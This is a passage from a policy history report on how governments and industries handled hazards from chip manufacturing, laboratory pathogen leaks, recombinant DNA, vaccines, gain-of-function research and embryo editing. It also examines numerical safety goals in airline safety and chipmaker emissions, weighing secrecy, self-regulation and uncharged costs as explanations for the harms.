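Chip workers are not strictly outsiders, because they took the job, but their unborn children were. In 1986 researchers led by Harris Pastides of the University of Massachusetts reported on pregnancies among women at a chip plant owned by Digital Equipment Corporation. In one production area, 39 per cent had ended in miscarriage, compared with 18 per cent among women outside production. The 39 per cent figure came from only 18 pregnancies, so the industry could reasonably say that it might be due to chance.

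Chipmakers then paid for larger studies, which confirmed the problem. In 1992 a team from the University of California, Davis, found more miscarriages among production workers at 14 companies. A Johns Hopkins team working for IBM found nearly three times the usual risk of miscarriage among the women most exposed to certain glycol ethers, solvents in the light-sensitive coating on wafers. Animal tests had pointed to these chemicals about ten years earlier. American companies largely replaced them during the 1990s, but production was moving to Asia by then. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2017 that South Korean researchers had still found the chemicals in materials from chip plants in 2009.

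South Korea's government later helped keep such information private. Families of sick Samsung workers wanted the company's records of chemicals in its factories, and in 2018 the trade ministry ruled that the records contained "national core technology". Samsung apologised to the workers that year and agreed to pay compensation.

The United States now funds chip factories directly through the CHIPS Act. A 1970 law normally requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they pay for it. In October 2024 President Biden signed an act that exempted subsidised chip plants from this review if construction started by the end of that year, if the support was a loan, or if the grant covered no more than a tenth of the cost. Supporters said that reviews could delay plants for years and that companies would still need permits for air and water pollution. Companies do still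 need those permits, but permits cover only hazards that regulators have already written rules for. Fairchild's tanks would have met the permit rules in 1981. A review can cover chemicals that have no limit yet, and residents can comment before construction begins.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had promised in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention not to develop such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the secret weapons programme who later moved to the United States, was not there but wrote that colleagues told him workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machines without replacing it.

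Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took away hospital records, though two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, went to Sverdlovsk with colleagues. They mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction that day. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible.

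Many of these people probably died because of the secrecy. Meselson's team found that victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if taken before symptoms start. A warning on the first day would have given most victims about a week to start treatment. Instead, doctors had to identify the anthrax themselves, after patients had begun to die. Health officials then gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The military moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and continued the programme.

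### Brucellosis in Lanzhou

The 2019 leak in Lanzhou, in north-west China, came from a state-owned company's livestock vaccine factory, which had no military secrets to protect. From 24 July to 20 August, the factory used expired disinfectant while producing a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes fever and joint pain and can last for years. Live bacteria escaped in the exhaust and drifted over a veterinary research institute and nearby homes.

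Staff and students at the institute began testing positive in November. In December officials announced that 181 people there were infected, and in early 2020 they withdrew the factory's licences for the vaccine. The city did not publish a total until September 2020, when it reported 3,245 infections, and the count had passed 10,000 by the end of that year. Officials reported no deaths. The company apologised, punished eight employees and began paying compensation, but most residents had lost the chance of early treatment, which makes the disease less likely to become chronic.

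### Secrecy, self-regulation and missing costs

People usually explain these failures by saying that the state kept the hazard secret, that the sponsor regulated itself, or that the programme did not pay for the harm.

| Case | Did the state hide the hazard? | Did the sponsor regulate itself? | Who bore the cost first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters on Chinese villages | partly | yes | villagers |
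| Long March 5B stages | no | yes | people under the path |
| US Air Force and NASA waivers | no | yes | people under the path |
| Silicon Valley solvents | no | no | residents |
| RCA in Taiwan | no | no | workers |
| Miscarriages among chip workers | partly, in South Korea | no | workers and their families |
| Sverdlovsk | yes | yes | residents |
| Lanzhou | for some months | partly | residents |

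Secrecy made the harm at Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou worse by delaying treatment, but it does not explain why the hazards existed. Anyone online could track the falling Long March 5B stages, and China still launched more of the rockets after the complaints of 2021.

Self-regulation explains more of these harms, but not all of them. The US Air Force could decide that its own rule cost too much, and people under the flight path could not appeal. Silicon Valley had separate regulators, but they didn't help because they had not thought about underground tanks, which suggests that regulators need to know what to look for as well as be independent.

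Missing costs appear in every row, but this is limited support for the explanation because all these cases were chosen for involving harm or a risk of it. The table can't show how often sponsors ignore such costs without any harm following. A better test is whether behaviour changed when the costs reached someone with power. Insurers got a review after the Xichang crash because they stood to lose money. Rocket builders are learning to bring boosters back to a chosen spot partly because a used booster is now worth something. For the 2013 Moon launch, if each of the 180,000 evacuees put the cost of a disturbed night at only 30 yuan, the total would be 5.4 million yuan, more than 300 times what the launch centre paid the two householders.

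The same problem arose in Britain, where the press and Parliament could ask questions. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through faulty drains at Pirbright, a site shared by a government laboratory and a private vaccine company, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The people in charge had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed who should pay. The ministry that licensed the site was also the laboratory's main customer.

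Making sponsors pay works best when victims can prove where the harm came from. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada could show who owned it, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had asked for. It is much harder to trace a particular illness to solvents in a well. RCA's workers waited 14 years for a final judgment, and the families in Los Paseos never learned why so many of their pregnancies had gone wrong.

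## Separating the sponsor from the safety regulator: biotechnology

In biotechnology, governments have tried for fifty years to avoid arrangements like Pirbright's, with mixed results. To be independent of a sponsor, a safety regulator needs the legal power to say no, access to data that the developer may prefer to keep private, enough expertise to understand that data, and political protection from people who want it to say yes.

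### The pause of 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people, so he contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz dropped the experiment.

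Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog genes inside bacteria. The result suggested that bacteria might copy dangerous genes too. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria drug resistance they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the pause, but no laboratory is known to have broken it.

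In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They had no accidents to learn from, so they ranked experiments by how dangerous they guessed each one might be. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical and biological barriers, such as sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead with such safeguards and that a few experiments should wait.

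The scientists at Asilomar had the expertise, but they were judging their own field. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of people and military uses from discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the pause, although both scientists had signed the letter calling for it. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion.

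A narrow agenda probably helped the meeting reach agreement in three and a half days. The pause was also easy to keep because it lasted only months, covered few experiments and came before anyone had a product.

### Rules attached to grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, with the help of a new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it paid for much of the research and could withdraw its funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded, and that most companies followed them voluntarily. Committees in both the House and Senate approved bills to regulate the research, but neither bill reached a floor vote.

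The race to clone the insulin gene showed the weakness of this arrangement. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a ring of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, was privately funded, so the guidelines did not bind it. In 1978 it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. Cohen had argued that Stanford could use its patent to make companies follow the guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that this worked.

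Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research by law instead. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to stop the research at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend the higher-risk work while a board of eight citizens studied it. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under an ordinance slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. As a law, the ordinance also covered private laboratories. The board's members were not experts, but they spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and their verdict was close to NIH's.

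NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly as scientists came to think they had exaggerated the danger. In 1981 it exempted most work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of the studies. The relaxation had limits, though it could look like researchers easing rules on themselves. When Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, the advisory committee, which by then had several members from outside biology, voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH money. The committee also had good evidence for relaxing the rules, since nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism in years of experiments.

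As that work shrank, the committee prepared in 1983 and 1984 to review experiments that put new genes into patients, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. NIH had already used its power over grants against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost NIH funding after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval at home.

But power over grants did not give NIH the data it needed. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked researchers about every trial that used the same type of virus to carry genes, and learned of 691 serious medical problems among the patients. The rules required researchers to report such problems promptly, but they had done so for only 39. The FDA, whose power over drugs comes from law, also reviewed gene therapy trials, and in 2019 NIH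 stopped reviewing them individually.

NIH now wants to replace the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules for all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural germs and toxins. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money. Companies that take no NIH money would still not be covered, and NIH asks the public how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

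### The genome project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to sequence all human DNA. James Watson, who first led NIH's part of it, promised to spend part of the budget on studying the ethical, legal and social effects. NIH started with about 3 per cent and later spent 5 per cent, while the Department of Energy, its partner, spent about 3 per cent. On a total budget of roughly $3 billion, those shares come to between $90 million and $150 million, more than any government had spent before on the ethics of one scientific project.

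Most of the money paid for research, such as tests of ways to offer screening for the cystic fibrosis gene and studies of what people understood about their results. The programme also changed how the project itself was run. Some early DNA samples had come from donors who had not properly consented or whose identity others might guess. In 1996 the two agencies required informed consent and better privacy protection, and laboratories had to collect new samples.

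Its advisers also proposed rules in 1995 to stop health insurers from using genetic information against people. Congress adopted part of the idea in a 1996 health insurance law, and a fuller version in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The 2008 law covers health insurers and employers, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no way to turn its studies into policy. The lawyer Lori Andrews, who chaired its main advisory group, resigned in 1996 after disputes with the genome institute over the group's support and independence. She later wrote that Watson had admitted wanting a group that would talk endlessly and achieve nothing. Only Andrews reported that conversation, but the group's structure would have suited such a wish, because the advisers could not delay any experiment and their budget came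 from the institute they advised.

The criticism is fair about national policy. Members of Congress introduced the first bills against genetic discrimination in the mid-1990s but did not pass the main law until five years after the genome project ended, so the studies at most helped a slow process along. The criticism is less fair about the project itself, because the sponsor could act directly on advice about DNA donors. An ethics budget can improve what a sponsor already controls if the sponsor is willing to listen.

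### Vaccine approval in 2020

The FDA can keep a vaccine off the American market no matter who paid for it, so Operation Warp Speed's contracts could not guarantee approval. But the president appoints and can dismiss the agency's commissioner. In an emergency, the law also lets the FDA authorise a product on weaker evidence than usual. In March 2020 the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19, and withdrew the authorisation in June after trials showed no benefit. In August the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefits of treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered, and apologised the next day.

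The agency committed itself in advance to standards for vaccines. In June it announced that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective. It then required companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. FDA scientists chose two months because vaccine side effects usually appear within six weeks.

The two-month rule made authorisation before the presidential election of 3 November practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance for weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement in papers for its outside advisory committee, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called it a "political hit job". Nine vaccine makers had publicly promised in September not to seek approval until large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. The companies had their own reason to want a strict regulator,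 because people would refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed.

Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the two months of data. The advisory committee discussed the application in a public broadcast on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, after the White House chief of staff had reportedly told Hahn to do so by evening or resign, which may have saved a few hours.

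The rule itself seems to have caused little delay. Pfizer was ready to apply eleven days after its first results, and doses were scarce that winter anyway. The review took longer than the wait for data, and British regulators authorised the same vaccine sooner, on 2 December. But a strict rule could lead to many deaths if a company had millions of doses ready while a disease was killing thousands of people a day.

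In Russia, by contrast, the health ministry was both sponsor and regulator. It oversaw the Gamaleya institute, which developed the Sputnik V vaccine, and it registered the vaccine on 11 August 2020 after tests on 76 people, a month before the large trial began. The vaccine seems to have worked. In February 2021 its developers reported in *The Lancet* that it was 91.6 per cent effective, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and could not get the underlying data. The European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization both began reviews but never approved it.

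In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62 per cent of Russians said they were unwilling to take Sputnik V. By the start of July about one Russian in six had received a first dose of any vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans, although Russia had registered its vaccine four months before the United States authorised one. The early registration explains only part of the difference, because many Russians distrusted vaccines and officials long before 2020, but it did not win them over.

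Two months of follow-up could not catch every side effect. If nobody in a group of 19,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 3 in 19,000, or about 1 in 6,300. Rarer side effects appear only after millions of people have had the vaccine. The table gives rates that American monitoring later found.

| Vaccine | Side effect | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
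| Pfizer | severe allergic reaction | 5 per million doses |
| Janssen | clots with low platelets | 4 per million doses |
| Pfizer, boys aged 16 and 17 | heart inflammation after the second dose | 106 per million doses |

A trial that vaccinated 20,000 people with Janssen's product had only about an 8 per cent chance of including one of the rare clots later linked to it. The actual trial did record one in a vaccinated man, but investigators could not rule out chance. Longer follow-up would not have helped much because the trial had too few people. Once the public was using the vaccine, the FDA had to rely on doctors' reports and electronic health records. The six clots that led to the pause in Janssen's vaccine were found among nearly seven million doses. In May 2022 the agency restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine. Faksova and colleagues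 (2024), who studied 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries, confirmed the known heart and clotting risks and found a possible link to a rare inflammation of the brain and spinal cord.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such "gain-of-function" experiments show which natural strains to watch and help researchers prepare vaccines. Critics say the knowledge is not worth the risk of starting a pandemic. NIH had funded both projects, so in weighing these arguments it was in effect judging its own choices.

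In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review such proposals before funding them. But the funding agency decided which proposals to send to the committee, which saw only a handful in its first five years and did not publish its members' names.

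NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how much a funder depends on what researchers report. NIH staff let EcoHealth modify bat coronaviruses on condition that it stop and tell them at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had seen such a result and not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. EcoHealth submitted a yearly report almost two years late, and the health department cut off its funding in 2024. The viruses in the late report were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. Scientists and governments still disagree about where the pandemic began.

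The Biden administration issued stricter rules in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reports that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus but objected that the public would not get details of the research under review.

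Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order requiring a replacement within 120 days. In June, NIH announced that it would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in certain foreign countries and suspend such funding everywhere else, according to the notice reproduced by the University of Maine. The deadline passed without a replacement, as Reason (2025) reported that September. For more than a year, researchers had no detailed definition of the banned work. Of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

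The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, sets the present rules. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of named pathogens or the idea of "pandemic potential".

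The researcher and the university first decide whether a project might qualify. If so, a new board reviews it and should advise the funding agency within 90 days. Funding agencies had until mid-October to set up the board and until mid-November to publish detailed guidance. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

The board is more independent than the 2017 committee. It serves all the funding agencies, must name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations. But the agencies create it, and it can only make recommendations. The president's office also has the final say on every agency's plan for applying the rules, which shifts judgment further from scientists with grants at stake and toward politicians.

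The board also gets most of its information from the people it is judging. It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is harmless. If auditors picked a quarter at random every year, a laboratory that filed one false declaration a year would have a 42 per cent chance that none of them was audited in three years. The penalty of up to five years without federal life-science funds would deter many people even at those odds.

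Lipsitch said the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had been largely positive about the 2024 rules, thought the new ones were meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should spend on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Vague rules can cover dangerous experiments that a list would miss, but researchers who cannot tell what is forbidden may abandon safe work, as the tuberculosis suspensions suggest.

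Private laboratories with no federal money are again mostly outside the rules. According to the policy, stopping their gain-of-function research would take a new law. A law can do this, since federal regulations already require every laboratory, private or public, to register before handling certain pathogens and toxins. But those regulations cover only the pathogens and toxins on a list, and a researcher can start with a pathogen that is not on it.

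### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father from infecting an embryo, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for little medical benefit. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and their effects are unknown. The twins could pass the edits on to any children they have.

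China's health ministry had banned the use of gene-edited embryos for reproduction in 2003, but its rules carried only minor penalties. He Jiankui's university in Shenzhen had put him on unpaid leave, and investigators found that someone on his side had forged the ethics committee's approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none told the Chinese authorities. The formal safeguards therefore failed mainly because the authorities lacked information.

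Officials acted quickly after the announcement. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, a charge that did not depend on gene editing. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal has faced up to seven years in prison. In 2023 the government also extended ethics review to more institutions, but the sociologist Joy Zhang of the University of Kent objected that the rules still did not deal properly with private ventures outside conventional research institutes.

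In the United States the ban works through the drug regulator, the FDA. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the FDA each year from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Because the FDA's authority covers companies, nobody can legally run such a trial, even with private money. Congress also forbids federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so the laboratory work before a trial depends on private money and is not subject to the conditions that NIH attaches to its grants. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive said it had raised $30 million for research on editing embryos. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at working in countries that allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates.

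## Programmes whose goal was safety

Governments have sometimes promised to reduce a harm by a given amount by a given date, or helped an industry to make such a promise. A drug regulator can keep a dangerous product off the market, but it makes no promise of that kind. In 1997 the United States set a numerical goal for reducing airline crashes, and in 1999 the world's chipmakers agreed to cut their emissions of a group of greenhouse gases. Congress also required SEMATECH, the American chip consortium, to spend money on cleaner manufacturing, but set no target. These efforts cost far less than a megaproject, but they come closer than anything in the earlier sections to deliberately steering a technology towards safety.

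### The 80 per cent goal for airline crashes

Between July 1994 and January 1997 American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. After one of them, the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island, President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice-President Al Gore. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) called on government and industry to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. The rate had dropped steeply between 1950 and 1970, then levelled off at a low level for two decades while traffic kept growing. Boeing projected that if the world's rate did not improve, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015.

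The commission did not think FAA inspectors alone could bring the rate down. It wanted the government to set the goal, companies to find ways of reaching it, and the FAA to use its legal powers against any company that would not cooperate. Its example was Boeing, which had agreed to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s before the government could finish writing a rule.

In 1997 the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, or CAST. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent people senior enough to commit it to action. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in a 2007 article for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation.

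CAST first sorted the accidents of 1987 to 1996 by type and then concentrated on the three deadliest: loss of control, crashes during approach and landing, and "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) found that these three types made up 58 of the 85 fatal accidents in American commercial aviation between 1988 and 1997.

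For controlled flight into terrain, an analysis team reconstructed ten well-documented crashes event by event and noted each mistake or omission. It then listed 106 fixes that might have prevented them, each with a score for effectiveness. An implementation team asked whether each fix was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, achievable without a long rule-making process and acceptable to the public. A similar study of approach and landing produced 192 more fixes. CAST turned the two lists into 13 projects.

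To compare projects across accident types, CAST gave every past accident a severity score and estimated how likely each project would have been to prevent it. Suppose three accidents score 10, 6 and 4. A warning device that costs $50 million would have had an 80 per cent chance of preventing the worst accident and no effect on the others, so it removes 8 of the 20 points, or 40 per cent of the risk. A training course that costs $10 million would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing each accident, so it removes 30 per cent of the risk and is much better value. Together they remove only 58 per cent, because in some cases either one alone would have prevented the worst accident.

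CAST estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. People with a stake in the plan made those estimates, but even a tenth of the saving would have covered the cost.

### Learning from safe flights

As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to study, and airlines began to look for hazards in ordinary flights instead. US Airways found from its flight recorder data that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. None had crashed there, but such approaches had played a part in two thirds of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents that the Flight Safety Foundation had studied. The FAA changed the approach procedure, and the airport installed a system to guide planes down at the right angle. At Reno, Nevada, airlines pooled their data and found that the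 cockpit alarm for nearby mountains often went off when there was no danger. Pilots learn to ignore such alarms. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported both cases.

Companies and pilots will not hand over records of their own mistakes if the regulator uses those records as evidence against them. CAST's members agreed not to pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. From the late 1990s the FAA also ran programmes in which pilots, mechanics and controllers could report honest mistakes without being punished, though it still took legal action over reckless behaviour. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it. The pilots explained that they had seen only taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the next crew could have made the same mistake. A national system for pooling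 such data now covers airlines that operate 99 per cent of American commercial flights.

This arrangement can also make a regulator too friendly. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used a voluntary programme to disclose that it had missed inspections for cracks on dozens of planes, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for days. The public learned of it a year later, after two FAA inspectors went to Congress. Southwest eventually paid a $7.5 million penalty.

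### How much safer, and why

When the ten years ended in September 2007, the airlines and the FAA had missed the goal. The Transportation Department's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives a three-year average of 0.022 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, against a target of 0.010. Several other figures from the same period look better.

| Measure | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
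| Fatal accidents, by the Transportation Department's count | 1994–96 to 2005–07 | 63% |
| Risk removed by CAST's projects, by its own model | to September 2007 | 73% |
| Fatality risk, as the FAA reports it | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |
| Average deaths a year, from 266 to 28 | 1994–96 to 2005–07 | 89% |

The commonly quoted 83 per cent is a fall in fatality risk, not in the accident rate, and covers a slightly later period than the goal did. According to NASA, it appears in the airline trade association's successful nomination of CAST for the Collier Trophy, an aviation award. The accident rate counts every fatal accident equally, while fatality risk also depends on how many people die. The average fatal accident killed about 44 people in 1994–96 and 14 in 2005–07, so any measure based on deaths improved faster. The starting years were also unusually deadly. GAO's figures work out at 176 deaths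 a year for 1988–97, against 266 for 1994–96.

Even the 63 per cent figure may be too high. If a rate of 0.010 was an 80 per cent cut, the starting rate was about 0.05, and a rate of 0.022 is a cut of only 56 per cent.

Luck also matters when accidents are this rare. With nearly 12 million flights a year, meeting the target would have meant three or four fatal accidents in three years, and there were about six. If the true risk had been exactly on target, the chance of six or more would have been about one in seven.

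Marion Blakey, then head of the FAA, told FlightGlobal in 2006 that the agency had known for some time that it would miss the target and was looking for new ways to measure progress. *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*, a White House review, records that from 2008 the FAA counted deaths per 100 million people on board and aimed to halve that rate by 2025. The new measure is closer to what passengers care about. Under the old one, a mechanic's fatal fall from a parked Boeing 737 in 2007 counted as much as a crash. But changing the measure just as the agency was missing its target made its record harder to judge.

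Flying was getting safer all over the world, so the goal may not deserve credit for the whole fall in the American rate, even though that rate had been flat for decades beforehand. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found that the risk of dying on a scheduled flight has halved roughly every ten years for five decades, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. Gallagher (2024), an insurance broker, gives their yearly figure as 7 per cent, which comes to 52 per cent over a decade. There were 11 major accidents worldwide in 2006, whereas the 1996 rate would have produced 30. That is a fall of 63 per cent, the same as the Transportation Department's figure for the United States.

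The timing also weakens the case for crediting the programme. The American rate had dropped to 0.026 by 2002, about half its starting level, though in April 2000 CAST had begun carrying out fixes for only two of its six problems. By October 2007 it had completed 40 projects, yet the rate was slightly higher than in 2004. Much of the early gain probably came from changes already under way. A 1997 rule required commuter planes with ten or more seats to meet the standards for large airliners. Airlines had also begun installing a new warning system, which compares a plane's position with a map of the terrain, before CAST reported on the subject or the FAA issued its rule requiring the system.

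The comparison with other countries slightly understates CAST's effect, because its fixes spread abroad. China committed to 27 of them, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas took its landing training. CAST probably sustained an existing improvement and added to it, but it does not deserve credit for anything close to the full 83 per cent.

### SEMATECH's environmental money

The push for cleaner manufacturing at SEMATECH came from outsiders who had seen solvents contaminate wells in Silicon Valley. The consortium's federal funding gave them an opportunity. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) records that the government had planned to provide this funding through fiscal year 1992. Congress would then have to decide whether to continue it.

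In January 1992 the Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, began pressing Congress to make safer chemicals part of SEMATECH's job. Its coordinator, Rand Wilson, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* that an "all-vegetable chip", a non-toxic one, would make American industry more competitive. SEMATECH's spokesman replied that the consortium was already doing a great deal. It had shown how to purify and reuse acid, and had replaced some arsine, a very poisonous gas, with solid arsenic.

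Congress set aside $10 million of SEMATECH's $100 million for the following year to be spent on environmental work. The campaigners could not have got this from the Defense Department because, as CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* explains, Congress had limited the department's power to change the research programme. Congress lost its own influence over SEMATECH's members when they stopped taking federal money after 1996.

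The research continued after that. In 1996 the National Science Foundation and an industry research body set up a $10 million centre at the University of Arizona, with MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as partners (NSF, *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 1996). SEMATECH later helped to fund it. Chipmakers had their own financial reasons to continue, because they had to buy very pure chemicals and then pay to dispose of them.

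SEMATECH's 10 per cent was a larger share than the Human Genome Project spent on ethics, and it paid for changes to factory equipment that members could use at once. But nobody set a baseline or a target, so it is impossible to test whether injuries or pollution fell faster than they would have anyway. The clearest improvement of those years involved glycol ethers, for which other solvents were available and miscarriage studies had produced a figure that companies could not easily dispute.

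### The agreement on perfluorinated gases

Chipmakers use perfluorinated gases to etch circuits and to clean the chambers where they coat wafers. Some of the gas escapes unused through the exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says these gases warm the planet about 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century, and some last for 50,000 years. Chip factories produced a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases, but fairly few companies were responsible, and each could estimate its emissions from the gas it bought.

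EPA started a voluntary partnership with American chipmakers in 1996, and similar groups formed in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In April 1999 their joint body, the World Semiconductor Council, promised to cut emissions of fluorinated greenhouse gases to at least 10 per cent below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. EPA's *Basic Information* calls this the first worldwide climate goal set by a whole industry. South Korean and Taiwanese companies used hardly any of the gases in 1995, so they measured their cuts from later years.

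The members cut emissions by 32 per cent, easily beating their target, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Industry exceeds emissions targets*. Semiconductor Digest credits two changes: equipment that destroys leftover gas in the exhaust, and a switch from older cleaning gases to nitrogen trifluoride. Nitrogen trifluoride is a more potent greenhouse gas than those it replaced, but it breaks apart almost completely during cleaning. A factory that uses 100 kilograms of hexafluoroethane, one of the older gases, typically releases about 60 kilograms of it, compared with about 2 kilograms for the same amount of nitrogen trifluoride. Counted as carbon dioxide and ignoring by-products, that is roughly 730 tonnes against 34.

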